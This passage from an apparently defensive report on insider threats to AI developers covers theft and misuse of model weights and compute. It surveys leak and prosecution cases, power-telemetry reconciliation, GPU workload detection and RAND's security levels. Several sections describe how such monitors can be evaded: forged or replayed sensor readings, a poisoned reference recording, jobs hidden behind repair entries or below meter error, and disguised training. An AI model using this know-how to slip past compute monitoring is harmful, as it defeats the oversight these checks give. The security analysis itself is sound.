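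This is only mildly reassuring for a developer. The low estimate of Schulte's theft, 180 gigabytes, is more than the 125 gigabytes needed to store a quarter of a compressed trillion-parameter model. The high estimate equals 34 complete copies of such a model at one byte per parameter. A better reason for optimism is that a thief needs most of a model's weights to run it, whereas stolen documents are useful individually. By August 2016, the press had published less than 0.1 percent of what Snowden took, and that was enough to start a worldwide argument about surveillance.

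The leakers also wanted other people to read what they had taken, which is how the authorities found out. The CIA's task force admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign government instead, the agency might still have been unaware of the loss in October 2017. Someone who steals weights to run them privately has good reason to keep the theft secret, and an insider who runs the model in place doesn't create a stolen copy that could be found.

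Snowden's case includes a small example of misuse in place, though none of these cases is mainly about it. According to the House committee, after applying for a job, he searched the network drives of people involved in the hiring for files about the decision. He also found the test for another position, with its answers, among the documents he had copied, and he passed the test. This apparently came to light only because his leak had prompted an investigation, so the NSA might never have learned of it if he had used his access just to advance his career.

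Snowden, Schulte, Teixeira and Manning also had security clearances, which most employees of AI developers do not. Snowden's vetting had gaps. The NSA checked the government's clearance database too early to see a note about his time at the CIA, and investigators who reviewed his clearance in 2011 never spoke to his former supervisors there. He took two lie-detector tests before moving to Hawaii, one inconclusive and one successful. Vetting may still have prevented other leaks by keeping people out, but clearances clearly can't replace monitoring, and AI developers have to rely on weaker vetting.

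Penalties are probably a weaker deterrent in the private sector too. Criminal laws specifically protect US defense information, and the sentences in these cases ranged from 15 to 40 years. Someone who stole a company's model weights would more likely face trade-secret charges, for which the federal maximum is 10 years per offense, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. An administrator who secretly ran a model on the company's own machines might only be dismissed, depending on what he was authorized to do there.

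### Why the cases give no rate

The share of administrators who leak can't be reliably estimated from the NSA's one known leaker among its 1,000 or so administrators. Snowden's case prompted the count, so the agency is not a fair sample of organizations with administrators. Because of turnover, more than 1,000 people held such jobs over the years. Most importantly, nobody knows how many others took something and kept it to themselves. The CIA's task force thought that the CIA could have missed a quiet theft from the vast majority of its mission systems.

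The public cases probably also underrepresent spies and insiders with private aims, who try harder to avoid the kind of publication that exposed Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira, or a confession like the one that exposed Manning. An administrator who wanted exclusive use of a frontier model would have more in common with these underrepresented insiders than with Snowden.

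## Insider cases at AI and cloud companies

Companies publish much less about their insiders than the US government has published about its leakers, so the record at AI and cloud companies consists mainly of a few prosecutions and some press reports. The two most relevant prosecutions concern engineers at Google and OpenAI, and neither involves a stolen model.

### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centers, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft, according to the Justice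 Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Accounts of the theft's size differ. The Justice Department counts pages. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), a law firm's analysis of the trial, gives the prosecution's figure of more than 1,000 unique files. The first indictment, in 2024, alleged more than 500.

The material described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train and run large models. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Justice Department does not list model weights among the trade secrets. Ding took designs for the layers beneath the software without needing to use those layers.

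A senior Justice Department official said that Ding had abused his "privileged access", a term security engineers usually reserve for administrator rights. McConnell, however, describes routine credentials, internal systems and approved tools such as cloud storage. This puts the case at the application layer. Google let Ding work with confidential material and was slow to notice what he did with it.

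His choice of destination may have helped him. A personal Google Cloud account is effectively an outside account, but traffic to it goes to Google's own service, which could easily be on a list of approved destinations.

In December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads, Google learned that Ding had been uploading files and confronted him. Prosecutors said he told an internal investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He resigned that month, less than two weeks after downloading the stolen files to his own computer. McConnell fairly credits Google with detecting the activity and referring it to law enforcement, but most of the material had left Google's network many months earlier.

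Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building three times to make it appear that he was there. A door log records only which badge was scanned, so an investigator also needs camera footage to see who carried it.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-size recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Federal agents arrested Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on October 9.

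The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the charge as using or endeavoring to use "an electronic, mechanical, or other device to intercept oral communications". The charge carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets.

The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* describes the allegations in the complaint against Alfozan. According to the complaint, he was not authorized to attend meetings in the room, and cameras recorded him near it several times before the security team found the device. He had allegedly used an internal productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of senior executives. Someone had also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building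 and hiding a recorder, and some of the questions mentioned the network address of the device that OpenAI found. On October 5, he allegedly went back and looked behind the television.

The method was physical, but much of this evidence comes from software that recorded what people typed into it. Someone who planned the same thing without asking an AI system for help might have left investigators little beyond the device and the camera footage.

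Prosecutors said in November that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, dozens of them from meetings and conversations at OpenAI in September. He had uploaded some to Dropbox and made AI-generated transcripts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the recordings totaled more than 160 hours and covered about three weeks. But the Justice Department says the device was installed around September 28, two days before OpenAI found it. If both accounts are right, most of the recording took place before the device was installed, and nobody noticed it at the time.

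OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" of Alfozan inappropriately accessing or removing model weights, source code or customer data. The statement doesn't cover confidential conversations or business documents, and OpenAI made it before prosecutors described the contents of his computer.

His lawyer first called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the only charge was under a recording statute, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. The defense has since described him as a tinkerer whose curiosity went too far, and says the government has no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

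Judge Alex Tse refused bail on October 19. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reported that Alfozan had held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12 and that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his entire bond. A week before the next ruling, prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On November 24, Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with a GPS monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quoted him as saying that the case so far involved "no spy story".

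Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reported that a prosecutor told the same hearing that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. Possession alone does not prove theft, which may explain how prosecutors could say both things. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

The case belongs to the building layer, but it happened in an office rather than a data center. A conference room normally has weaker entry controls than a server room, and a microphone in it can't read a model's weights. According to the Financial Times, staff found the device during a routine check of the room. A company would probably have to find an unauthorized device in a server rack the same way.

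### Warnings inside OpenAI

In November 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation of earlier security complaints by OpenAI employees. Most of it rests on people whom Reuters does not name:

| Reported claim | Basis | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Staff took security concerns to top leaders and the board, and some concluded that keeping pace with competitors mattered more to management | Five unnamed people | It invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states |
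| Anyone with access to the shared code repository could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work | Five unnamed people | Its most sensitive work is mostly in separate repositories with strict controls; the shared one holds no model weights |
| OpenAI did not regularly review the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models | Three unnamed people | It now reviews them regularly |
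| Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, recently took charge of securing internal systems | Two unnamed people | None quoted |
| In August, Sottiaux moved a quarter of the production engineers to work on security infrastructure | One unnamed person | None quoted |

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann also said the company's recent actions showed its security program "doing its job". One named critic, Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

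The five sources mainly complained that permissions were too broad, which is an application-level problem. It became more serious as AI improved, because an AI agent can now search the shared repository, whose size and complexity may once have deterred thieves. Outsiders who take over an employee's account also get that employee's permissions. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached internal systems, including the repository.

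The sandboxes are closer to the infrastructure. Employees often modified them for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems, according to Reuters' three unnamed sources. An engineer who can alter a sandbox may also be able to alter what it records and where it can connect. The sources were worried mainly about outside attackers, but an insider could exploit the same weakness.

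The reassignment of engineers is the most striking claim and has the least support. If it is true, OpenAI gave up a good deal of product work for security. But a quarter of the engineers is hard to evaluate without knowing the total, and "security infrastructure" could mean anything from login systems to firmware checks.

### Supervised engineers in Microsoft's cloud

The closest public example to an infrastructure-level insider case at a cloud provider involves a risk rather than a known theft. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the work and entered the engineers' commands. The escorts often had much less technical skill than the engineers and couldn't reliably tell whether a command was harmful.

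Microsoft defended the arrangement, saying that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data. Within days, it announced that engineers in China would no longer support the department's cloud.

No engineer in China could act without a cleared American, but the effectiveness of this control, like that of the NSA's two-person rule, depended on whether the second person understood the task.

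AI developers that rent computing power have a similar problem but less information. The provider decides who maintains the host systems and who supervises them, and a developer may never learn which country those people work in. It can ask the provider to use supervisors who understand the work and to record every maintenance session for the developer's staff to review. Confidential computing would help more, since it doesn't depend on the supervisor.

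McConnell warns that criminal groups contact disgruntled and recently dismissed workers, offer them money and give them malicious software, and that some groups place their own people in companies under false identities. He notes that an administrator who sells access needs different monitoring from someone who slowly copies documents for a foreign state. For the administrator, he suggests looking for misuse of privileges, unusual access and sudden changes in behavior. Data-center contractors seem particularly exposed to this recruitment, since many work for companies that the AI developer doesn't vet.

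Insiders can also take users' data rather than the company's own technology. Federal prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo, in a scheme to give Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. Abouammo received hundreds of thousands of dollars, prosecutors said at his trial, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An employee at an AI company could similarly read customers' conversations with a model for somebody else. Anyone who can read the memory of the servers that run the model could do that without opening the customer database.

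### The missing case

Sorting the cases by layer shows how little they reveal about the people who run the servers:

| Case | Layer | Information involved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Application | Documents on AI infrastructure | Convicted |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Building (an office) | Recordings of meetings | Awaiting trial; pleaded not guilty |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Application | Private user information | Convicted |
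| Microsoft's supervised engineers | Cloud maintenance | No known theft | Microsoft changed the arrangement |

None of these cases shows anyone taking a frontier model's weights through a hypervisor, firmware, a console or physical access to a server, but that is not very reassuring.

Ding left files in an account under his own name, and OpenAI's security team had the recorder itself as evidence. But someone who copied weights from memory and never published them might leave only a login that looked like routine maintenance, since ordinary logs don't record memory reads.

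A company that discovers a breach or theft may not disclose it. OpenAI, for example, lost information about GPT-4 to an outside hacker in 2023. According to the company, the intruder got only into Slack channels that all of its employees could use. OpenAI did not announce the breach at the time, and the press reported it the following year. Companies often have no legal duty to disclose a theft that doesn't involve personal data, and they have good commercial reasons not to. They can also dismiss an administrator without explaining why.

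Prosecution narrows the set of cases further. Alfozan faces only a recording charge, even though investigators have his computer and say they have hundreds of audio files. A case against an administrator who secretly ran a model would require proof of what he ran, and he would have tried not to leave any.

The lack of such cases is still some evidence that few insiders have stolen frontier weights. If many had, somebody would probably have tried to sell or publish a copy by now, and other people would have recognized the model. As with the intelligence leaks, this argument applies only to thieves who want money or attention, not to spies or insiders with private aims.

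Insiders may also have had easier ways to learn something valuable than attacking a hypervisor. Ordinary permissions gave access to thousands of pages of infrastructure designs at Google and to details of unrelated projects at OpenAI. As companies tighten those permissions, more of the remaining risk will lie with the people who maintain the machines.

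## Comparing power and GPU telemetry with approved jobs

A host administrator who starts an unapproved job may be able to hide it from the scheduler's list and the host's logs, but the accelerators still use electricity. Telemetry reconciliation compares the power the machines drew with the power the approved jobs should have needed, so that someone can investigate any difference.

Most of the related research is about how an outside inspector could verify what a company or country does with its AI chips. The inspector must distrust everyone at the site, while a developer worried about one dishonest insider can rely on most of its staff. Inspectors also mainly look for large training runs, but an insider may need only a few servers. The research therefore probably understates how well a developer could predict the power use of its own jobs and overstates how easily the developer could find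 a small unapproved job.

### From a list of jobs to an unexplained remainder

A developer could make the comparison like this:

1. It keeps a ledger of approved jobs, with the devices each one uses and its start and end times. The ledger also lists every device without a job, including spares and machines awaiting repair, since an insider could use those too. The scheduler can supply most of this, but its administrators shouldn't be able to edit the ledger.
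2. It collects readings from meters outside the hosts' control, for example on the cable that feeds each rack. The people who run the hosts shouldn't administer the meters.
3. It aligns the times. If the meter's clock is a minute behind the scheduler's, every job will seem to draw power for a minute before it starts.
4. It estimates how much energy the approved jobs, the idle devices, and the cooling and other equipment should have used, and subtracts this from the reading.
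5. If the remainder is larger than measurement error can explain, somebody investigates. They might look for a repair ticket first, and then find out which devices were busy and who had logged in to them.

As a formula:

*remainder = metered energy − (expected energy of approved jobs + idle energy of unused devices + cooling and other overhead)*

A large positive remainder suggests a job missing from the ledger. A negative one is also worth investigating. If the ledger lists a job that drew no power, either the job crashed or someone invented the entry, perhaps to cover a job they plan to run later.

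The method fails if an insider stops an approved job and runs their own on the same devices, because the total hardly changes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assume in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the declared work ran, and point out that a power meter alone can't confirm this. The owner of the stopped job might notice, but it's safer to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Thiergart co-wrote, suggests re-running part of the declared work on trusted machines.

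### A worked example

In a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each draws 1.2 kW under load and 0.3 kW when idle, so the total is 12 MW when all are busy. An administrator secretly starts a job on 64 accelerators that the ledger lists as idle. Each one's draw rises by 0.9 kW, so the job adds 57.6 kW.

A 1% error in the comparison would be about 120 kW on the building's total, twice what the job adds, so the job is undetectable at that level. For a rack of 72 devices drawing 86.4 kW, a 1% error is about 0.9 kW, roughly the added draw of a single device.

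| Meter covers | Devices | Draw at full load | 1% error | Smallest job above the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 10,000 | 12 MW | 120 kW | 134 devices |
| Ten racks | 720 | 864 kW | 8.6 kW | 10 devices |
| One rack | 72 | 86.4 kW | 0.9 kW | About 1 device |

Sixty-four devices are enough to do real harm. NVIDIA's B200 has 192 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold the one-terabyte model from the earlier example, and 64 could run eight copies. An insider would have trouble hiding the job by using one device in each of 64 racks, because a model of this size needs several closely connected devices. Running a single copy on one eight-device server would add 7.2 kW to its rack, which is about eight times the error.

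Adding up the rack meters may also give a more accurate total than the building's own meter. If the errors of the 139 racks are independent, they partly cancel, and the error of the sum is about 0.86 kW × √139, or 10 kW. The 57.6 kW job would then stand out even in the total. But meters of the same make may all be wrong in the same direction, in which case the error is again 120 kW. Measuring for longer averages out random noise but doesn't reduce this shared error.

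A developer could also count device-hours instead of kilowatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a data center could show that it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation. The cluster in the example provides 240,000 device-hours a day. Verifying 99% of them leaves 2,400 unverified, which is too few for a frontier training run but more than the 1,536 that the 64-device job needs.

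### How well anyone can predict a job's power use

The 1% error is optimistic because it has to cover errors in both the meter and the estimate of how much power the approved jobs should draw. If that estimate is off by 5%, the uncertainty on a rack is 4.3 kW, nearly five devices' worth. If it is off by 10%, the uncertainty exceeds the 7.2 kW that one copy of the model adds.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the sources of this uncertainty on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The same kind of arithmetic, in a 16-bit number format common in AI, used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mostly on the numbers the GPU was multiplying. Multiplying zeros took less energy. Idle power also varied, with one GPU drawing 62.9 watts before any software had started on it and 96.2 watts just after a heavy job.

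They then worked out how much hidden computation could fit inside these uncertainties:

*hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation*

Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the GPU's capacity. The hidden operation with the lowest measured energy use takes about 0.51 picojoules, so the uncertainty about the declared work could conceal 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 0.90 of the GPU's capacity. The uncertainty about overhead adds 0.26. The total, 1.16, can exceed the GPU's capacity because hidden work can use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast.

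This is an upper bound, since it assumes that everything favors the cheater at once. Kimpson and colleagues also tested cheating in practice by running the declared operations on numbers that take less energy to process. They used the energy saved for hidden work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity, and matched the total energy of an honest run.

A verifier who can re-run the declared work lowers the ceiling from 1.16 to 0.34 if the clock speed is known. Further assumptions about the type of hidden work and the state of the GPU lower it to 0.059. The measurements cover one GPU model in one cluster, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim to know how the uncertainties add up across a facility.

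For a developer checking on its own staff, the lower figures are probably more accurate. A host administrator doesn't usually choose the numbers that a colleague's training run multiplies, and the developer can look up how much power the same job drew on the same machines last week. An insider who wrote the approved job could do much more to make room for a hidden one.

### Which readings to trust

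The power sensor built into NVIDIA's GPUs is the cheapest instrument for a developer to use. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 GPUs and checked some of their sensors against a meter connected between the GPU and its power supply. NVIDIA claimed that the sensor was accurate to within 5 watts, but in these tests the error was proportional to the power drawn. It was mostly within 5%, which is 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700.

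They also found that the sensor in an A100 measures for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When they ran a load that switched between high and low power on the same cycle, the standard deviation of the error reached 30%. The H100 has the same gap in one of its settings, but its default reading is a one-second average. Later work suggests these problems have persisted. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports averaged readings and low sampling rates in built-in sensors generally, and *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) still cites the 25% figure for recent NVIDIA devices.

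This matters a good deal to someone measuring the energy use of a short program, but less to a developer looking for unapproved jobs. In the worked example, a device's draw quadruples when it goes from idle to busy, and a sensor with a 5% error will easily detect the change. Yang and colleagues also found that each GPU's readings rose almost perfectly in line with its true draw, so changes in the readings are more reliable than their absolute values.

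The bigger problem is that software on the host reads the sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that whoever controls this software could invent readings, or replay old ones from an authorized job while a hidden one runs. A host administrator has that control. As one remedy, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that the chip or a network switch sign its measurements with a private key in a secure enclave, so that nobody can forge them afterwards.

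External meters avoid this problem and can be far more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated laboratory meter, connected to the power supplies of a server with four H100s, with a stated accuracy of 0.07% plus 0.04% of its measuring range. But *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that external meters need dedicated equipment and don't scale easily to large clusters. One meter per rack is a reasonable compromise, since the example cluster would need 139 meters instead of 10,000.

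A BMC can also report a server's power draw, but the report is only as trustworthy as the BMC's firmware and administrators. Network counters record traffic rather than computation, and a job that fits on one server may produce very little traffic. The counters are more useful for noticing that someone has copied weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes taps on the connections between servers, which would log random samples of the data going in and out of the accelerators. The paper describes this as somewhat less difficult than tapping the connections between individual chips, which carry terabytes of data a second, compared with around 100 gigabytes a second between servers.

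| Instrument | What it measures | Precision | Who could alter the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack or building power meter | All electricity through one cable | Well under 1% for a laboratory meter; 1% in the example | Whoever installs, calibrates or reads it |
| Accelerator counters | Power, temperature, memory and activity of each device | About 5% for power, with gaps in time on some models | Host administrators, unless the chip signs the readings |
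| BMC | Power and temperature of one server | Depends on the server's sensors | BMC administrators; anyone who can change its firmware |
| Network counters | Traffic through each port | Counts data, but says little about computation | Network administrators |

No single instrument in this table is enough. But different people usually administer them, so if a host administrator falsified the accelerator counters, they would still disagree with the rack meter's readings.

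### Recognizing a job from its readings

Comparing telemetry with approved jobs shows whether a device was busy when it should have been idle. Researchers have also tried to tell what kind of work the device was doing.

*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) contains monitoring logs from a university supercomputer, including processor, memory and file activity. It also includes the scheduler's log, so the readings can be compared with the scheduled jobs. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) supplied 3,430 labelled jobs and invited others to identify the workloads from the readings. According to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), the system had 224 servers with two GPUs each. Its users had no reason to disguise their jobs, so the data are better for testing whether readings can be matched to accurately recorded jobs than whether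 they can reveal disguised ones.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training could still be detected when it was disguised. They recorded nine built-in counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU. The runs included training, answering questions with existing models, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, and in 421 of them the researchers tried to disguise training as something else. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% for the hardest disguises that it hadn't encountered before. They assume that nobody can tamper with the counters.

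About 3% of the runs without training set off a false alarm. If that rate held in a cluster with 10,000 accelerators, all answering customers' questions, each check would produce about 300 false alarms.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, so they didn't have to trust the GPU's own counters. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and could tell training, inference (using a finished model) and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect was training a small add-on to a model in short bursts between long stretches of inference. Their program detected this 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time when they added a rule that looked for a brief dip in power at the end of each training step.

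These programs are trained to recognize forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU while it ran only approved work, then flagged anything different. This is closer to what a developer wants, since an unapproved job can be anything. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among approved inference, usually about three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

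But the GPU was idle for more than eight of those hours. There were no false alarms during the 28 minutes when the model was answering questions, but a test that short can't rule out as many as six an hour. Anything close to that rate would be unworkable on a cluster with thousands of GPUs. The model also had only 168 million parameters.

Kimpson also showed that someone could sabotage the monitor by tampering with its reference recording of approved work. Adding 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms on approved work, so nothing revealed the tampering. An infrastructure engineer could have the same effect by running a private job while colleagues were making the recording. Kimpson therefore recommends supervising the recording and occasionally running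 a known unapproved job to check that the alarm goes off.

A single meter for a whole data center can sometimes detect training too. In large training runs, thousands of accelerators compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this and found that a program that tracks the rhythm would detect at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter only has to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

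In the simulation, though, the hidden run accounted for 90% of the computing load's peak power, and several smaller training jobs counted as innocent background. The 64-device job in the worked example is about half a percent of the total. The method might detect executives secretly giving most of a data center to an unannounced model, but it would not detect an administrator secretly using eight servers.

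These 2026 studies all look for hidden training, but an insider can use a frontier model without training anything. Someone secretly running the company's own model would draw much the same current as the approved copies nearby. A monitor like Kimpson's, which has learned to accept that pattern, would probably not flag it. Checking the ledger would still expose the job, because it shows that the device should have been idle.

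### A contractor who mined cryptocurrency

People have used their employers' computers for private jobs such as cryptocurrency mining, which turns computing time directly into money. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired Jonathan Khoo as an IT contractor in January 2018. He had access to its servers and supercomputers for work on data archiving and software support, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers*. He used that access to modify the systems and mine Ethereum and Monero.

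Khoo made about A$9,400 from mining cryptocurrency on CSIRO's systems, using computing time that cost CSIRO at least A$76,000, according to Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty*. CSIRO noticed that something was seriously impairing its systems and called the police. Khoo pleaded guilty to charges that included unauthorized modification of data to cause impairment, and a court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community, according to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*.

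Khoo was an infrastructure-level insider who ran off-the-books jobs, so his case matches this problem more closely than any of the AI company cases described earlier. It is also somewhat encouraging, because he was caught fairly soon after starting the job. But the police say he was discovered because the systems were impaired, not because anyone compared power use with approved jobs. Miners have an incentive to use as much computing power as they can for as long as possible. Someone who wanted a few hours of a frontier model's advice could use idle machines on a quiet night, and might not slow anyone else down.

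### False alarms and undetectable jobs

After a repair, technicians often test a server at full power without a job in the scheduler. If the server has eight accelerators, the test leaves 7.2 kW unexplained, as much as a secret copy of the model would. A failed job can also leave its devices idle while the ledger lists them as busy, or stuck at partial load after the scheduler has stopped tracking them. In a large cluster, investigators could soon face so many false alarms that they stop looking closely.

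The developer could also record maintenance in the ledger, but anyone able to mark a server as "under repair" could then use that entry to hide a job. To guard against this, the developer could require a second person to approve long repairs, and compare the maintenance entries with the technicians' tickets and the door log.

Reconciliation is almost useless against the theft of weights, because copying a file takes very little power and carrying a drive out of the building takes none. If sending a terabyte over the network added 100 watts to a server's draw, that would be less than an eighth of the error on a rack in the worked example.

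Power readings also can't show what an approved job computes. A researcher with permission to run a model could use it for a forbidden purpose without changing how much power the accelerators draw. An administrator who secretly queries a running copy of the model adds only a little to a load that varies with customer requests. In that case, comparing the amount of text the model produced with the amount in the query log would be better, using records that the host's administrators can't edit.

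### Use by AI developers

It is unclear whether any AI developer compares metered power with its approved jobs to look for insiders. The experiments in the 2025 and 2026 research used individual GPUs, small groups of servers and simulated data centers, not a developer's own clusters.

Developers and cloud companies already have some of the data. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study, done for energy planning, that measured how much power language models used across part of Microsoft's cloud and found systematic differences between training and inference. Kimpson and colleagues note that the power swings of large training runs are big enough for data-center and grid operators to treat them as an engineering problem.

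For a developer that owns its machines, much of the remaining work would be organizational. It would need to put people who don't run the hosts in charge of the meters and the ledger, and pay someone to investigate usage that the approved jobs don't explain, which mostly turns out to be repairs. A developer that rents its computing power would also need rack readings from the provider. If several customers share a rack, the provider may not want to share these readings because they would reveal something about the other customers' work.

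## What security experts require at each level

Power meters can reveal an unapproved job only after it starts, so a developer still has to decide which lower layers to lock down first, and how tightly. Much of the expert advice starts from the five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

RAND's levels cover only copying the weights, one of the three harms described earlier. They leave out tampering and misuse of a model's legitimate interfaces. Many measures against theft would also hinder an insider trying to run the model in place or delete its logs, but a developer could reach a high level and still know little about unrecorded jobs on its systems.

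### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, according to its methods chapter (its conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and six were prominent in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and only two specialized in insider threats. RAND had no separate group for data center operators, though some of the experts may have run data centers.

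With help from security experts, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. It looked for evidence that each had worked in a real attack on some digital system. A vector without such evidence could stay on the list if most of the experts who commented on it expected it to emerge, or if several said it had been used in attacks that never became public.

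RAND has no separate category for infrastructure-level insiders. One category covers people whom an attacker bribes, blackmails or places in a job. Another includes badly protected extra copies of the data. A third covers "unauthorized" physical access to the machines, a label that doesn't fit a repair technician who has authorization.

The experts then scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for five classes of attacker. The score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are RAND's judgment of where the experts'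 opinions centered.

RAND used these scores to help decide which level each security measure belongs in. A measure goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it prevents. For example, if bribing a technician scored 1 for the two weakest classes and 3 for the third, the defences against it would start at SL3. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, partly to make sure several protections overlap.

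The scores are least certain for the attacks most relevant here. Experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, but their views on physical access, supply chains, eavesdropping and the recruitment of insiders varied widely. They did agree that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort. Many of the national security experts said that most of the attacks by highly resourced states that they knew of had never become public, so scores based only on public cases would be too low.

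### Insiders from SL1 to SL5

At SL1, a developer mostly relies on the security of its cloud provider's data centers and on modern hardware with a root of trust. SL2 adds guards, visitor logs and a key management system, and requires the developer to keep weights only on servers, which rules out the laptops that Thiergart mentioned. But SL2's threat model explicitly excludes insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

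SL3 is the first level to address insiders. RAND groups them with organized criminals and industrial spies because stopping them takes a similar investment, although the specific defences only partly overlap. SL3 requires that authorized users work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and that more than one person approve sensitive actions. The developer also needs an insider-threat program, an outside team that tests what an insider could do, and two independent security layers, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

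At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software alone for critical protections. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave and protect the monitoring logs. SL4 is also the first level to include confidential computing, "when available". SL5 requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except where a model is in production, and supervising everyone who enters the room. Even people with approved access should be unable to take large amounts of data out.

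The table sorts the main measures by layer. Each level also includes everything required below it.

| Layer | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and backups | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies | Central storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output | Completely isolated network |
| Key management | All keys in a key management system | Several people approve sensitive actions | Strong random keys enforced | No alternative way to retrieve keys |
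| Host and hypervisor | Frequent software updates | Comparison with a reference copy | Confidential computing, when available | Defences against leaks through timing and other side effects |
| Firmware and BMC | Inventory of network devices | Hardware sourcing with security in mind | Source-code audits of hardware | Formal verification of key components; very few suppliers |
| Building and hardware | Guards; visitor log | Sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices | More guards; no personal devices near the machines | Supervised access for everyone; device inspections |
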